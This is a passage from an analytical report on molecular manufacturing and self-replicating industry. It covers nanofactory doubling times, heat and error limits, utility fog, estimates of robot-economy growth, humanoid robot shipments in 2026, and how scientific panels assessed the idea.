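Going from one kilogram to a million tonnes is a billionfold increase, which takes about 30 doublings. That is 30 hours if each doubling takes an hour, 30 days if it takes a day, and 30 years if it takes a year. The starting mass matters much less than the doubling time, because starting with a gram instead of a kilogram adds only ten doublings.

Phoenix used similar reasoning to estimate how long it would take to get from one fabricator to a full-sized factory. The process requires 56 doublings, most of which take at least five production cycles because larger factories also need walls, computers and spare parts. He put the total at 250 to 300 cycles, or about 40 days, if every design worked the first time. A second factory would follow within 12 hours. If the factories kept doubling at that rate, their total mass would reach a million tonnes in less than two more weeks.

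These calculations assume that the doubling time stays constant. It probably wouldn't, because half the growth happens in the last doubling, when demand for materials and power is highest. The table gives the heat the machines would release during that doubling, using Drexler's figure of 3 MJ per kilogram and Phoenix's figure of 500 MJ per kilogram.

| Doubling time | Time from 1 kg to 1 million tonnes | Heat at 3 MJ/kg | Heat at 500 MJ/kg |
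|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 hours | 420 gigawatts | 69,000 gigawatts |
| 1 day | 30 days | 17 gigawatts | 2,900 gigawatts |
| 1 year | 30 years | 0.05 gigawatts | 8 gigawatts |

Human energy use averages around 20,000 gigawatts. Phoenix's machines could not keep doubling hourly up to a stock of a million tonnes, because at that size hourly doubling would take more than three times the world's energy use. Daily doubling would take about a seventh of it. The total energy needed would not stop Drexler's machines, but supplying it might be an obstacle. If they ran on natural gas, the last hour of hourly doubling would use about two hours of world gas production, all of which would have to be delivered to the right places.

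Foresight expects nanofactories to cut the doubling time of capital to days or less. That may be true of the first few tonnes of nanofactories, if they work at all. But capital also includes pipelines, power stations and ports, and nanofactories that depended on these could outgrow them within weeks.

### Feedstock and heat

A machine that places molecules by position can't tolerate impurities in its supply. If one molecule in a billion were the wrong kind, a fabricator would encounter roughly one per nanoblock. Phoenix noted that extremely pure, complex chemicals can cost thousands of dollars a gram, and concluded that the fabricator would have to do the final purification itself.

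Drexler's *Nanosystems* proposes purifying the feedstock by passing molecules through a series of receptors, each shaped to hold the right kind. If each receptor let through one wrong molecule in a thousand, five in a row would let through one in 10¹⁵. But a contaminant that closely resembles the wanted molecule may get past every receptor nearly as easily. Simple feedstocks reduce this risk, because fewer molecules closely resemble a small one.

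Rare elements would be less of a constraint. Phoenix allowed for a few metal atoms as a catalyst in each fabricator, or micrograms per kilogram of factory. At that rate, a million tonnes of factories would need a few kilograms of the metal.

Heat limits the speed of each factory as well as the total. Phoenix would cool his with a liquid containing tiny capsules of ice, an idea from Drexler. Melting ice absorbs so much heat that less than two litres of the liquid a second would carry away 200 kilowatts. The liquid would flow through channels only 1 micron by 16 microns, and pushing it along their whole length would take very high pressure, so he split the factory into eight slabs with separate cooling. This looks workable on paper, but a refrigeration plant outside the factory would have to refreeze the capsules, and the 9 kilograms doesn't include that plant.

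Faster copying makes heat harder to remove. A factory that uses 500 MJ per kilogram of product and builds its own mass in an hour has to get rid of about 140 kilowatts for every kilogram it weighs. If it took 1,000 seconds, the figure would be 500 kilowatts. Small machines have a lot of surface for their volume, but this makes them easy to cool only when they are spread out. When they are packed together in a factory or piled up, the heat has to leave through the surface of the pile or through coolant channels.

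### Broken parts and misplaced atoms

Drexler estimated that natural radiation has up to a 3 per cent chance of damaging a cubic micron of delicate machinery each year. At the upper rate, the yearly risk for one nanoblock is 0.024 per cent. But a cube of machinery five microns wide with no spare parts would have a 98 per cent chance of failing within a year, and Phoenix's factory is vastly larger than that.

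He got round this by putting nine units wherever eight would do. A group then fails only if at least two of its nine units fail, and the probability of that is about 36 times the square of the probability that one fails. Apply the rule to groups of nanoblocks, then to groups of groups, and so on:

- a single nanoblock fails with a probability of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ a year
- a group of nine, with about 2 × 10⁻⁶
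- nine of those groups, with about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰
- nine of those, with about 10⁻¹⁸

Phoenix used four layers of spares, which raised the mass of the fabricators by about 60 per cent. He calculated that the whole factory would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a year, even if nanoblocks were ten times more fragile than he expected.

The mathematics is right if failures are independent. Phoenix recognised that a single particle could break that condition by destroying several neighbouring fabricators, and he relied on shielding to make this rare. Spares don't help against a design fault, because every fabricator has the same one.

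Chemical mistakes are more worrying than radiation. Radiation would spoil only about one nanoblock in ten million per production cycle, or about ten billion blocks in a factory of this size. Phoenix's design does not include a way to correct mistakes during construction, so he required that they not be much more common than radiation damage. Each nanoblock has up to 1.4 billion atoms, so this allows roughly one ruinous mistake per 10¹⁶ atoms.

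Drexler's calculated error rate for mature systems, one in 10¹⁵ operations, would miss that target by a factor of about ten if every mistake ruined a block. Many wouldn't, since a stray atom inside solid diamond may do no harm. A factory that could find and discard bad blocks could also tolerate a much higher error rate. Nine-for-eight spares begin to help once fewer than about 3 per cent of units fail, which corresponds to one ruinous mistake in about 40 billion atoms. CBN's carbon placements succeed around 93 per cent of the time, so about one in 15 fails.

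Checking each nanoblock would be a large job. Phoenix calculated that the blocks for one product have a combined surface of 34,000 square metres, and he suggested checking them only after they had been joined into bigger blocks, which have less surface. Waiting risks letting a misshapen block jam the machine that joins the blocks. Replacing missing blocks can also take an entire extra production cycle, and he allowed for one whenever the factory was making another factory.

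### A complete parts list

A factory can copy itself only if it can make every part it contains, including the parts of the machines that make the parts. Engineers call this closure. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* cites a Lego robot built in 2002 that assembled a copy of itself, and points out that a modern industrial country can make most of the equipment its industry uses. The robot, however, started with finished parts that other people had moulded and wired. The industrial country comes close to closure, but it needs millions of workers and grows slowly.

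Drexler's mills make closure hard because each station does only one reaction. Every different part in the factory may need new stations, and the parts in those stations may need more stations. The list might stop growing at a manageable length if most parts use the same few reactions in different orders. Phoenix pointed out that nobody had counted how many stations a complete set would need. This was one of his reasons for choosing programmable fabricators, which can switch from one part to another.

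He shortened the list in other ways. Apart from the fabricators, nearly everything in his factory consists of plain diamond or graphite with no detail finer than about a nanometre, so designers would not need to work out the chemistry of each part separately. Identical fabricators would follow the same instructions at the same time. He estimated that a file of 10 to 100 gigabytes would probably describe the whole factory, with a terabyte as the worst case. A laptop could store even the larger file, so the amount of information is not an obstacle.

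Still, nobody seems to have published a full list of parts for any nanofactory, with a method for making each. On the blog selenite0, Phoenix answered a critic who doubted that a machine made of carbon could have motors, which normally use electromagnets. He replied that tiny motors driven by static electricity would be enormously more powerful for their size, and that many of them together would be enough. This is a reasonable answer if such motors work as Drexler calculated. Phoenix added that his paper was already about 80 pages long and that he would welcome help filling in the design.

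A factory that can make almost all of its own parts may still replicate slowly if the rest are hard to get. If it had to import 1 per cent of its mass, a million tonnes of factories would need 10,000 tonnes of imports. That much steel wouldn't matter much, but 10,000 tonnes of CBN's molecular tools would take a long time to get. Rintamaki, who is otherwise sympathetic to *Nanosystems*, says he will stay sceptical about making large objects until he sees it done, because experiments always turn up difficulties that calculations miss.

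### Bacteria, flies and rats

Living things make complete copies of themselves, so they offer another way to estimate how fast machines might do so. Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, takes this approach in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note. Some bacteria double within hours, but Forethought thinks they may be too simple to build complicated machines, so it looks at animals with brains. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. From these figures, Forethought estimates that the fastest doubling time robots and other machines are likely to eventually reach is days or weeks.

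By the doubling formula, a kilogram of machines that copied themselves as fast as rats would become a million tonnes in about three and a half years. If they doubled every 20 minutes, like *E. coli*, it would take ten hours. Real bacteria never grow anywhere near this much, because they run out of food or poison themselves with their own waste. Both doubling rates apply to small populations in ideal conditions.

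Forethought supports its estimate with another calculation, in which 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10¹⁴ humanoid robots, about a billion times as many as people had made by 2025. Manufacturers usually work faster and more cheaply as they make more of something, and Forethought extends that trend over the whole billionfold increase. Starting from a doubling time of about a year, it gets a final doubling time of a few days on cautious assumptions, a few hours on middling ones and less than a second on aggressive ones. Less than a second is implausible for building robots, so the calculation is weak evidence of how fast they could multiply. Forethought itself warns that slower improvement in factories or other equipment could limit the overall rate.

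Food gives animals a large advantage over machines. A rat eats proteins and fats that other organisms have already made, and only has to take them apart and rearrange them. An industry that started from rock would have to mine, crush, smelt and purify its materials before it could shape anything. A nanofactory supplied with finished chemicals would be more like the rat, but the calculation would then have to include the chemical plant.

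Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, is a better comparison. It makes its own food from carbon dioxide, water, dissolved minerals and sunlight, and in good conditions it doubles in about 1.5 to 4.5 days. Fast copying from simple ingredients is therefore possible. However, duckweed needs those ingredients as gas or in solution, and it builds almost no supporting structure, with no wood and hardly any roots.

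None of these organisms is a general-purpose machine that can take a new design for a pump and build it by the next day. A cell can be quick partly because its enzymes repeat the same few thousand reactions, much like Drexler's mills. Forethought suggests that replicators might follow something like an instinct to stop copying and start building more complicated machines, or might take instructions from an AI, but it offers no design for either. The biological doubling times show that complicated things can copy themselves in days, but not how much slower a system would be if it also had to make turbines, computer chips and robots.

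## Building robot bodies, with and without molecular manufacturing

Ordinary factories already make robots, so molecular manufacturing would have to compete with them. A nanofactory might build better robots, with stronger and lighter parts, or build them more quickly. Production speed matters more for how fast the number of robots could grow. If AI could do the work, conventional industry might double that number about once a year without any new chemistry.

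### What better parts would do

A human-sized robot needs a frame, motors for its joints, a store of energy, sensors and a computer. *Utility Fog* (J. Storrs Hall, 1993) gave figures for several of these. Hall, a computer scientist then at Rutgers University, based his computers on Drexler's analysis and his motors on other designs on paper, and assumed that both would perform as calculated.

| Part | With molecular manufacturing | Today |
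|---|---|---|
| Frame | Diamond fibre; diamond is about five times as stiff as steel and less than half as dense | Steel, aluminium, carbon fibre |
| Motors | Up to a billion watts per cubic centimetre | A few tens of watts per cubic centimetre in a good electric car |
| Energy store | Hydrogen, 33 kilowatt-hours per kilogram | Lithium-ion battery, about 0.25 kilowatt-hours per kilogram |
| Sensors | No figures | Ordinary cameras, force and touch sensors |
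| Computing | A billion instructions a second per cubic micron | AI chips, usually in a data centre |

By Hall's figures, a motor a tenth of a millimetre wide could supply a kilowatt, which is plenty for a robot. Such motors would have to be spread thinly, because he expected them to lose about ten parts per million of their power as heat, which at full power is 10 kilowatts per cubic centimetre. The robot's knee couldn't shrink to match its motor, because the joint still has to carry the robot's weight and whatever it is holding, so its size depends on the strength of the frame. Hall assumed that crystals built atom by atom would have a tensile strength of at least 100,000 pounds per square inch, which he called high for steel but low for modern composites.

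Molecular manufacturing can't increase the energy a fuel contains. Running a robot for a day at a constant kilowatt would take about 100 kilograms of lithium-ion batteries, or less than a kilogram of hydrogen before losses. But ordinary factories can also make hydrogen tanks and fuel cells, and a robot that works indoors can plug itself in.

Molecular manufacturing would greatly reduce the power a robot's computer needs. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses an estimate that a million billion operations a second would match a human brain. The plausible range spans a factor of ten thousand. By his figures, present AI servers use about 400 watts to compute at that rate. Each of Hall's processors would run about a billion instructions a second on a few nanowatts, so a million of them would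 need only a few milliwatts. The advantage would be smaller than these figures suggest, because one of Hall's instructions does less than one of the operations that AI chips count. A robot can also take its orders by radio from a data centre, and then the computer's weight hardly matters.

A robot that works in a factory doesn't need any of these improvements. Faster construction might be a bigger advantage. Phoenix's tabletop nanofactory, which would make 4 kilograms of product in three hours, could make the parts for a 60-kilogram robot in about 45 hours. At his figure of 500 megajoules per kilogram, making them would take as much electricity as an average American home uses in nine months.

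### Utility fog

Hall's main proposal, utility fog, was a much stranger kind of body. It would consist of foglets, robots about a tenth of a millimetre across with twelve telescoping arms each. Every arm ends in a three-fingered gripper that locks onto a neighbour's gripper and passes power and messages through it. When all the foglets hold on, their arms form a lattice of triangles like the girders of a bridge. The fog changes shape when layers of foglets slide past each other, hand over hand.

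Hall compared the fog to a television screen, where a picture moves although the pixels stay still. In the same way, a chair could move across a room full of fog while each foglet stayed in place, forming part of the chair only as the chair passed through its position. The fog could also take the form of a body. At Hall's density of a trillion foglets per cubic metre, a person-sized figure of 70 litres would contain about 70 billion foglets and weigh 14 kilograms.

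Loose fog would also be weak, about as strong as low-density polyethylene, the plastic in many carrier bags. The foglets could pull in their arms to shrink the fog to a fifth of its volume, making it as dense as water. Two lattices threaded through each other and pulled tight would be about as strong as ivory, but couldn't flow. Hall therefore suggested a composite robot, with diamond-fibre bones, motors and power sources embedded in fog, which would assemble them differently for each job. He described this robot in one paragraph and did not work out a design.

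The fog depends on near-perfect motors. When layers slide at full speed under full load, each cubic centimetre handles about 700 kilowatts. Hall's solution was to use the arms being pushed as generators, so that nearly all of this energy is recycled. If the motors lost 5 per cent, a respectable figure for ordinary ones, the fog would still give off 35 kilowatts of heat per cubic centimetre and destroy itself at once. Hall's figure for motor losses is ten parts per million, which reduces the heat to 7 watts per cubic centimetre.

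Foglets would have aluminium oxide shells, because a room full of tiny diamond machines could explode like coal dust. Making those shells requires another set of reactions, and CBN's experiments, which used carbon, hydrogen and silicon, provide little evidence about them. The fog also could not copy itself. Hall thought that making foglets able to handle atoms would complicate them enormously, so he left their production to a separate machine about the size of a breadbox. Nobody has built a foglet, and a factory able to make billions of them could make a simpler robot first.

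### Why give a robot a human shape?

People designed stairs, doors and drills for human bodies, so a humanoid robot can use them. Forethought expects many early robots to be humanoid for this reason. Existing factories could use them with little rebuilding.

The advantage of a humanoid body shrinks once machines build factories for other machines. Binder points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a robot doesn't need to grip a drill and squeeze its trigger if someone bolts the drill to its arm. For automating deliveries, a self-driving van makes more sense than a humanoid driver. He also thinks robots could do a lot with poor hands, since amputees farm and weld with a split hook that has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

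Calculations about growth often use humanoids because a robot that can do everything a worker does has an obvious price and wage. But the system that copies itself would be a whole set of factories rather than any single robot, and most of its machines would look nothing like a person.

### How fast could conventional robots multiply?

Drexler was sure that assemblers would arrive before an industry of self-copying conventional machines. Forethought reverses that order and describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers, perhaps by watching their work through phones and advising them. Forethought estimates that better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again, for a combined increase of about tenfold. In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and fully automated factories make more robots. The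 third stage is nanotechnology, although Forethought allows that a sufficiently capable AI might develop it early.

For the second stage, Forethought made two estimates of how long a stock of robots and factories would take to double, using present technology but plenty of AI to run it. One compares what factories own with what they produce:

doubling time = value of physical capital / value added per year

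In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that output had been more buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Forethought's summary table inverts this ratio of stock to output, but its worked example uses it correctly. Two years looks optimistic because complex factories often take more than a year to build and human labour accounts for roughly half the cost of production. But automated factories could run all night, and Forethought guesses that AI management would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Its final estimate is a year or less.

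The other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night does three times as many hours, and if AI controls it with the skill of the best workers, it might do twice as much per hour. It would then do $240,000 of work a year. If the robot costs about $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

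Doubling in five months is too fast, because the price of a robot covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. Suppose the maker spreads that cost over ten years of production. If the number of robots doubles every year, the maker has to pay for a new factory out of one year's production, so the factory cost per robot rises tenfold. With a doubling time of T years, it rises by a factor of 10/T. If factory costs made up the whole $100,000, the robots would break even at a doubling time of about two years. If they made up 30 per cent, it would be about 15 months. Doubling in five months would also require building new factories within weeks, where today they take one to two years.

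After these corrections, Forethought's estimate is one to two years. It then cuts this by up to half, because AI would do the human office work for almost nothing, and again arrives at about a year or less. Forethought is right to trust this estimate less than the other one, since the $40,000 wage would fall once robots were plentiful.

Its main text gives an initial doubling time of about a year, but the appendix that contains both calculations ends with "a few years". Going from 100,000 robots to a billion takes about 13 doublings, which would take about 13 years if each doubling took one year and about 40 years if each took three.

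### Counting the mines and power stations

Both estimates leave out much of what robots need. A factory's value added excludes the steel and electricity it buys, and steelworks and power stations need capital of their own. Binder tries to include everything. He starts with US government tables for 2017 that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He adds the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, then solves for the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together. In his model, chips and robots replace the workers, so the industries that make them must expand too.

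Binder finds that such an economy could double about every year if it reinvested everything, and that robots wouldn't be the main constraint. A $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. Most of the doubling time is the time that machinery, metals, buildings and power need to reproduce themselves.

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All output reinvested, 2017 methods | About 1 year |
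| The same, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Solar, batteries and nuclear instead of fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years |
| Production methods adapted to robots | 4–8 months |

The last row comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, where Binder combines several uncertain improvements, such as cheaper equipment with a shorter life. All five figures apply to an economy that already consists mainly of heavy industry, and Binder expects today's economy to take several years to reach that point. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

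Binder's result agrees with Forethought's, but isn't an independent check on it. Forethought credits Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the factory ratio, and Tom Davidson, one of Forethought's two authors, commented on Binder's work. Binder's method is more thorough, though, and can be used to test particular objections. Scarcer metal ores, for instance, would slow growth very little. Oil is more of a problem, because building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves.

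One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* thought the most advanced computer chips would be the bottleneck, because they are complex to make and the equipment takes a long time to deliver. Binder replied that chips are a small part of total capital, so the economy could afford to build far more chip plants early on. He conceded that he hadn't looked into it in detail and that his tables might hide the problem by grouping chipmaking into a larger industry. The objection seems strongest for the first few doublings, when the necessary machines haven't been built and more spending can't immediately supply them. Less advanced chips are easier to produce in quantity and may be enough for some robots.

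In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, and that the economy grows slowly only because human workers don't multiply at that rate. He gave no data for this doubling time, which is hard to reconcile with the two years for US manufacturing, but his point that the supply of workers limits growth holds at either speed.

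### Getting faster with practice

Forethought expects each doubling of the number of robots to come sooner than the one before, as manufacturers gain experience. If robots become twice as easy to make, their number grows twice as fast. Across the economy, production has to double about three times before costs halve. In computer hardware it takes between one and two and a half doublings, and in chemicals and energy it can take ten. The figure for robots is one doubling, but it comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't provide the raw data. Forethought assumes that halving the cost of robots takes between one and five doublings.

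If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. Twelve doublings, which would produce about 4,000 times as many robots, would take less than six years, compared with twelve years at a constant doubling time. If the pattern continued, the number of robots would become infinite at the end of the sixth year, so it has to break down before then.

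The experience curve can't show how quickly an industry could double, because it measures a product's falling cost, and some production steps take a fixed time however cheap they become. Ordinary concrete, for example, takes about four weeks to reach its rated strength. Builders can use something else, but an industry that doubled every week would have to replace a great many processes like this one.

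In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* (January 2026), Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discussed the case for weekly doubling and the limits that natural resources might set. They kept the same three stages, ending with atomically precise manufacturing. A commenter on the piece said that tooling and supply chains have always held manufacturers back more than design has. AI can quickly shorten the design work, but factories still have to make the machine tools.

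### Humanoid robots in late 2026

Shipments of humanoid robots are growing very fast from a small base. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Counterpoint then counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Smart Analytics Global put the first-half total lower, at 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).

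The two firms disagree more about how the robots are used. Counterpoint puts over 60 per cent of them in entertainment, research and the production of training data, with 13 per cent in manufacturing and 5 per cent in logistics. Smart Analytics Global assigns more than 70 per cent to industrial and commercial uses. Some of the gap may come from how the firms define their categories, since a robot that performs at a shopping centre for a fee could count as either entertainment or commercial use.

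Shipments that quadruple in a year double every six months, which is faster than Forethought's estimate. But people build these robots, using parts and materials from much larger industries. A business this small can double without new mines or power stations, so its growth is weak evidence of how fast a self-replicating industry would grow.

Prices are already lower than Forethought assumed. Unitree, a Chinese company, sells its child-sized G1 for about $13,500. AgiBot, the largest maker, took in about $300 million in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), and shipped 9,700 robots. That comes to about $31,000 each, or less if some of the money came from other business. But these robots can't yet do a labourer's job, so they earn far less than Forethought's $240,000 a year.

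Tesla started making its Optimus robot on a high-volume line in California in October 2026. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports that Elon Musk wants to make 20,000 a week, or about a million a year, by the end of 2027. Tesla has not published a price or the number it has built, according to Tesla Mag's *Optimus* (2026). The hands are still unfinished, and China's restrictions on rare-earth magnets limit the supply of parts, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). Musk hopes to solve the remaining problems with design, reliability and working life by the end of 2027.

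No manufacturer seems to have published how often its humanoids break down. Musk has said some parts of Optimus need more work so that it doesn't wear out quickly. Counterpoint's analysts think shops open around the clock reveal weaknesses that laboratory tests miss.

Wear would matter less to the growth of a whole industry than to a customer with one robot. A robot that lasts a tenth as long costs roughly ten times as much per year of work. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the economy still doubles in just over two years when both robots and computing cost ten times the central estimate. This assumes that robots can do the repairs, because if people had to, the supply of mechanics would limit the supply of robots.

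### Who steers

A robot body is of little use without competent control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for more than half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. Machines did much better when a person controlled them. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons have used them to operate on patients.

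Binder concludes from this that hardware isn't the bottleneck. Tesla's trouble with hands suggests he is a little too confident, at least about hands that are cheap and last for years. But he is right that better control would make many existing machines far more useful.

Many developers now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction in words into movements. They train these models on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. By 2026, robots running such models could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with simple grippers. Large language models, which are better at planning than at movement, could provide higher-level control of robot arms and drones. Some firms have begun to add world models, which predict what will happen next, to help robots cope better when something moves unexpectedly. Unitree's research spending nearly tripled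 in the first nine months of 2026, mainly because of AI models and computing, according to Global Times' *Unitree's post-IPO results show strong revenue growth* (2026).

Some of these robots now work on production lines, including AgiBot's, which load machines and do assembly work for makers of electronics and car parts. But Counterpoint still classed factory and warehouse use as proof of concept in December 2026. According to iProfesional's *Así es el plan de Tesla para producir robots humanoides* (2026), Musk said in October that Optimus needed more work before it could handle open-ended tasks. Tesla is building what it calls an academy, where robots will practise and generate training data.

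The growth estimates are very sensitive to how well AI directs the robots. If AI directed Forethought's $100,000 robot at half the pace of an average worker, the robot would earn $60,000 a year instead of $240,000, and would take 20 months to pay for itself instead of five. If it also needed a human minder, it might never pay for itself.

Binder expects AI to be able to control robots by the time general AI arrives. He argues that some remote jobs already require real-time control and spatial reasoning, so an AI that could do every remote job could also operate a robot. Forethought expects AI to be able to do office work before physical work, because recordings of physical tasks are scarce and expensive to make. These views are compatible, because an AI could write most of the world's software without being able to do every remote job.

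Molecular manufacturing would supply the computing power to control robot bodies but not the skill, and it could even make control harder. A cubic inch of utility fog would contain 16 million processors, and Hall thought a central controller under human oversight would be hopeless for so many. He suggested the foglets might allocate work among themselves through something like a market.

### What conventional machines can't do

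Doubling about once a year requires AI that can do nearly all physical work and a set of industries that together make everything they use, but it doesn't require molecular manufacturing. Binder's doubling time of four to eight months also relies on conventional machinery, with production reorganised around robots.

A doubling time of weeks is much less certain. Forethought estimates it from the experience curve and from how fast animals breed, and neither method provides a design for a system that could double that quickly. Molecular manufacturing might provide one, but so might an improved form of ordinary automation that nobody has worked out. With mid-range assumptions, Forethought's experience-curve calculation even gives a doubling time of a few hours. The nanofactory calculations also give doubling times of hours and come with partial designs, but these need molecular machinery that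 doesn't exist.

At one doubling a week, going from 100,000 robots to a billion would take about three months instead of 13 years. A nanofactory that couldn't copy itself might still speed up the slower growth by making parts that are hard to get. Motors driven by static electricity, like those Phoenix proposed, need no rare-earth magnets, and Hall's computers wouldn't need a chip plant. To help in this way, molecular manufacturing would only have to produce a few components well, which is much easier than building the whole robot or another factory.

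## How scientific reviews and forecasters have judged the idea

Between 2004 and 2015, two official panels, one roadmap project and one grant-maker assessed molecular manufacturing. None cited a proof that it is impossible. Only the roadmap, which Drexler helped to write, treated it mainly as a question of how and when it could be achieved.

### The British academies, 2004

The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, Britain's science and engineering academies, published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* on 29 July 2004. The engineer Ann Dowling chaired the working group, which included scientists, a philosopher and an environmental campaigner. The group was more concerned with the safety of nanoparticles than with self-copying machines, which it discussed on only two pages. The notes to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* reproduce both passages about these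 machines.

On page 28 the group wrote that it had found "no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in peer-reviewed research. In an annex it went further, writing that most scientists believed a mechanical self-replicating nano-robot was impossible. But it ended the annex with the weaker claim that "making a mechanical self-assembler is well beyond the current state of knowledge", which leaves open the possibility that someone will eventually build one.

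The group relied on the letters between Drexler and Smalley, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist who doubted that such a machine could handle the energy flowing in and out of it. It cited no survey of what most scientists believed. It noted that no agency had funded the research and that experiments had made no progress in about 20 years, and blamed fundamental scientific difficulties for both. But a field without funding would produce few experiments whether or not the idea was sound.

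The group was also judging the free-floating assembler of 1986, which it described as able to make any object. Open Philanthropy was therefore unsure whether the criticism applied to the factories Drexler had since proposed.

### The US National Research Council, 2006

The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) was a review, which Congress had ordered, of the US nanotechnology programme. James Williams of Ohio State University chaired the committee of 23, including an IBM researcher, a lawyer, a business-school professor and a member of a Californian church. Whitesides was one of twelve outside reviewers of the draft. Mark Welland, a Cambridge nanotechnologist who had served on the British working group, advised the committee, so the two reviews were not entirely independent.

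Congress had asked whether molecular self-assembly could make materials and devices. After a workshop in February 2005, the committee answered yes to both in its chapter *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), since manufacturers already used it to make membranes and simple medical sensors. It also considered a harder question that Congress hadn't asked, whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision. Simple self-assembly would not be enough, because it cannot correct errors and the yield becomes negligible once a product has enough parts.

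The committee concluded that the range of reactions, error rate, speed and energy efficiency that molecule-positioning machines could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It did not identify a specific mistake in Drexler's calculations or confirm that they were correct. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory.

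The committee compared Drexler's work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and with recent studies of space elevators. A rocket put a satellite into orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator. The comparison fits the committee's verdict, because careful calculations about devices nobody can yet build have a mixed record.

Both camps had reason to be dissatisfied. Drexler later told Open Philanthropy that opponents had tried to stop the study, then pressed for a negative conclusion, and that the recommendation to fund research disappeared from the executive summary. He is the only source for this account. His supporters presented the result as encouraging, with the headline *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. The headline is fair, but the committee wanted experiments because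 it could not tell whether the factories would work.

### The roadmap of 2007

By contrast, *Productive Nanosystems* (2007), by Battelle Memorial Institute and Foresight Nanotech Institute, set out what researchers should build next. Its contributors described it as a "call to action". Battelle is a research organisation that helps to run several US national laboratories, three of which hosted meetings.

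The 17-member steering committee included Drexler and several eminent chemists, such as Charles Lieber of Harvard and Fraser Stoddart, who later shared a Nobel Prize for molecular machines. Drexler was also one of three technical leaders and one of five editors, and his employer, Nanorex, was a sponsor. Lieber and Stoddart are not on the list of workshop attendees. Jones is on that list but is not named among those who supplied material.

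The contributors wrote that physics-based modelling "indicates that this path will lead to the emergence of revolutionary capabilities". This is much more confident than the National Research Council's verdict a year earlier, and the executive summary mentions no new experiment that would explain the difference. The contributors admitted that experts disagreed strongly about how quickly these capabilities would emerge. The Foresight Institute (2007) published working papers alongside the roadmap, including one on diamond mechanosynthesis and another on the limits of bottom-up assembly.

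The roadmap's practical recommendations have held up better than its forecast. The contributors asked for stable, reproducible microscope tips, tools that pick up and transfer building blocks in known configurations, and arrays of positioning devices working in parallel. CBN's tool molecules largely meet the first two requests, but nobody has built such arrays on a useful scale. Drexler said in 2014 that the roadmap had little visible impact, perhaps because it lacked the right sponsors and its recommendations were too diffuse.

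### Open Philanthropy, 2015

Open Philanthropy, then a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published its review in June 2015. Nick Beckstead prepared it and disclosed that he had previously worked with Drexler at Oxford. He relied mainly on conversations with Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, Moriarty and Adam Marblestone, a neurotechnology researcher at MIT who also advised Open Philanthropy.

Beckstead's review of atomically precise manufacturing (APM) concluded that there is "no scientific consensus on whether APM is feasible in principle". The interviewees generally thought that some form of it was plausible, but Beckstead could not establish which capabilities each of them believed in, such as large products, high speed or self-copying. He called the review shallow and did not try to judge the technical arguments. It is therefore a good guide to what a few informed people thought in 2014,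 but it offers little evidence about the chemistry.

The interviewees also thought that dangerous capabilities would be extremely unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless a government ran a secret project. Marblestone expected even a secret project to leave traces in chemical shipments, budgets and researchers' time. CBN's history is a reason for some caution, because in 2023 titotal did not notice its years of unpublished work. CBN's results were nowhere near dangerous, however.

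Official interest continued in August 2015, when the US Department of Energy held the workshop at which Drexler presented his light-driven box. The workshop gathered proposals but did not assess whether they would work.

Three years later, Umbrello and Baum (2018) reviewed the technology's likely effects on society in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*. They wrote that it "may not be feasible" but that nobody should dismiss it, citing ribosomes, atom-moving microscopes and the Nobel Prize that Stoddart shared. These examples are better evidence for some kind of molecular machine than for a factory. Their better reason for studying the subject was that an unlikely technology can deserve attention if its effects would be very large.

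### Four positions, and what might change them

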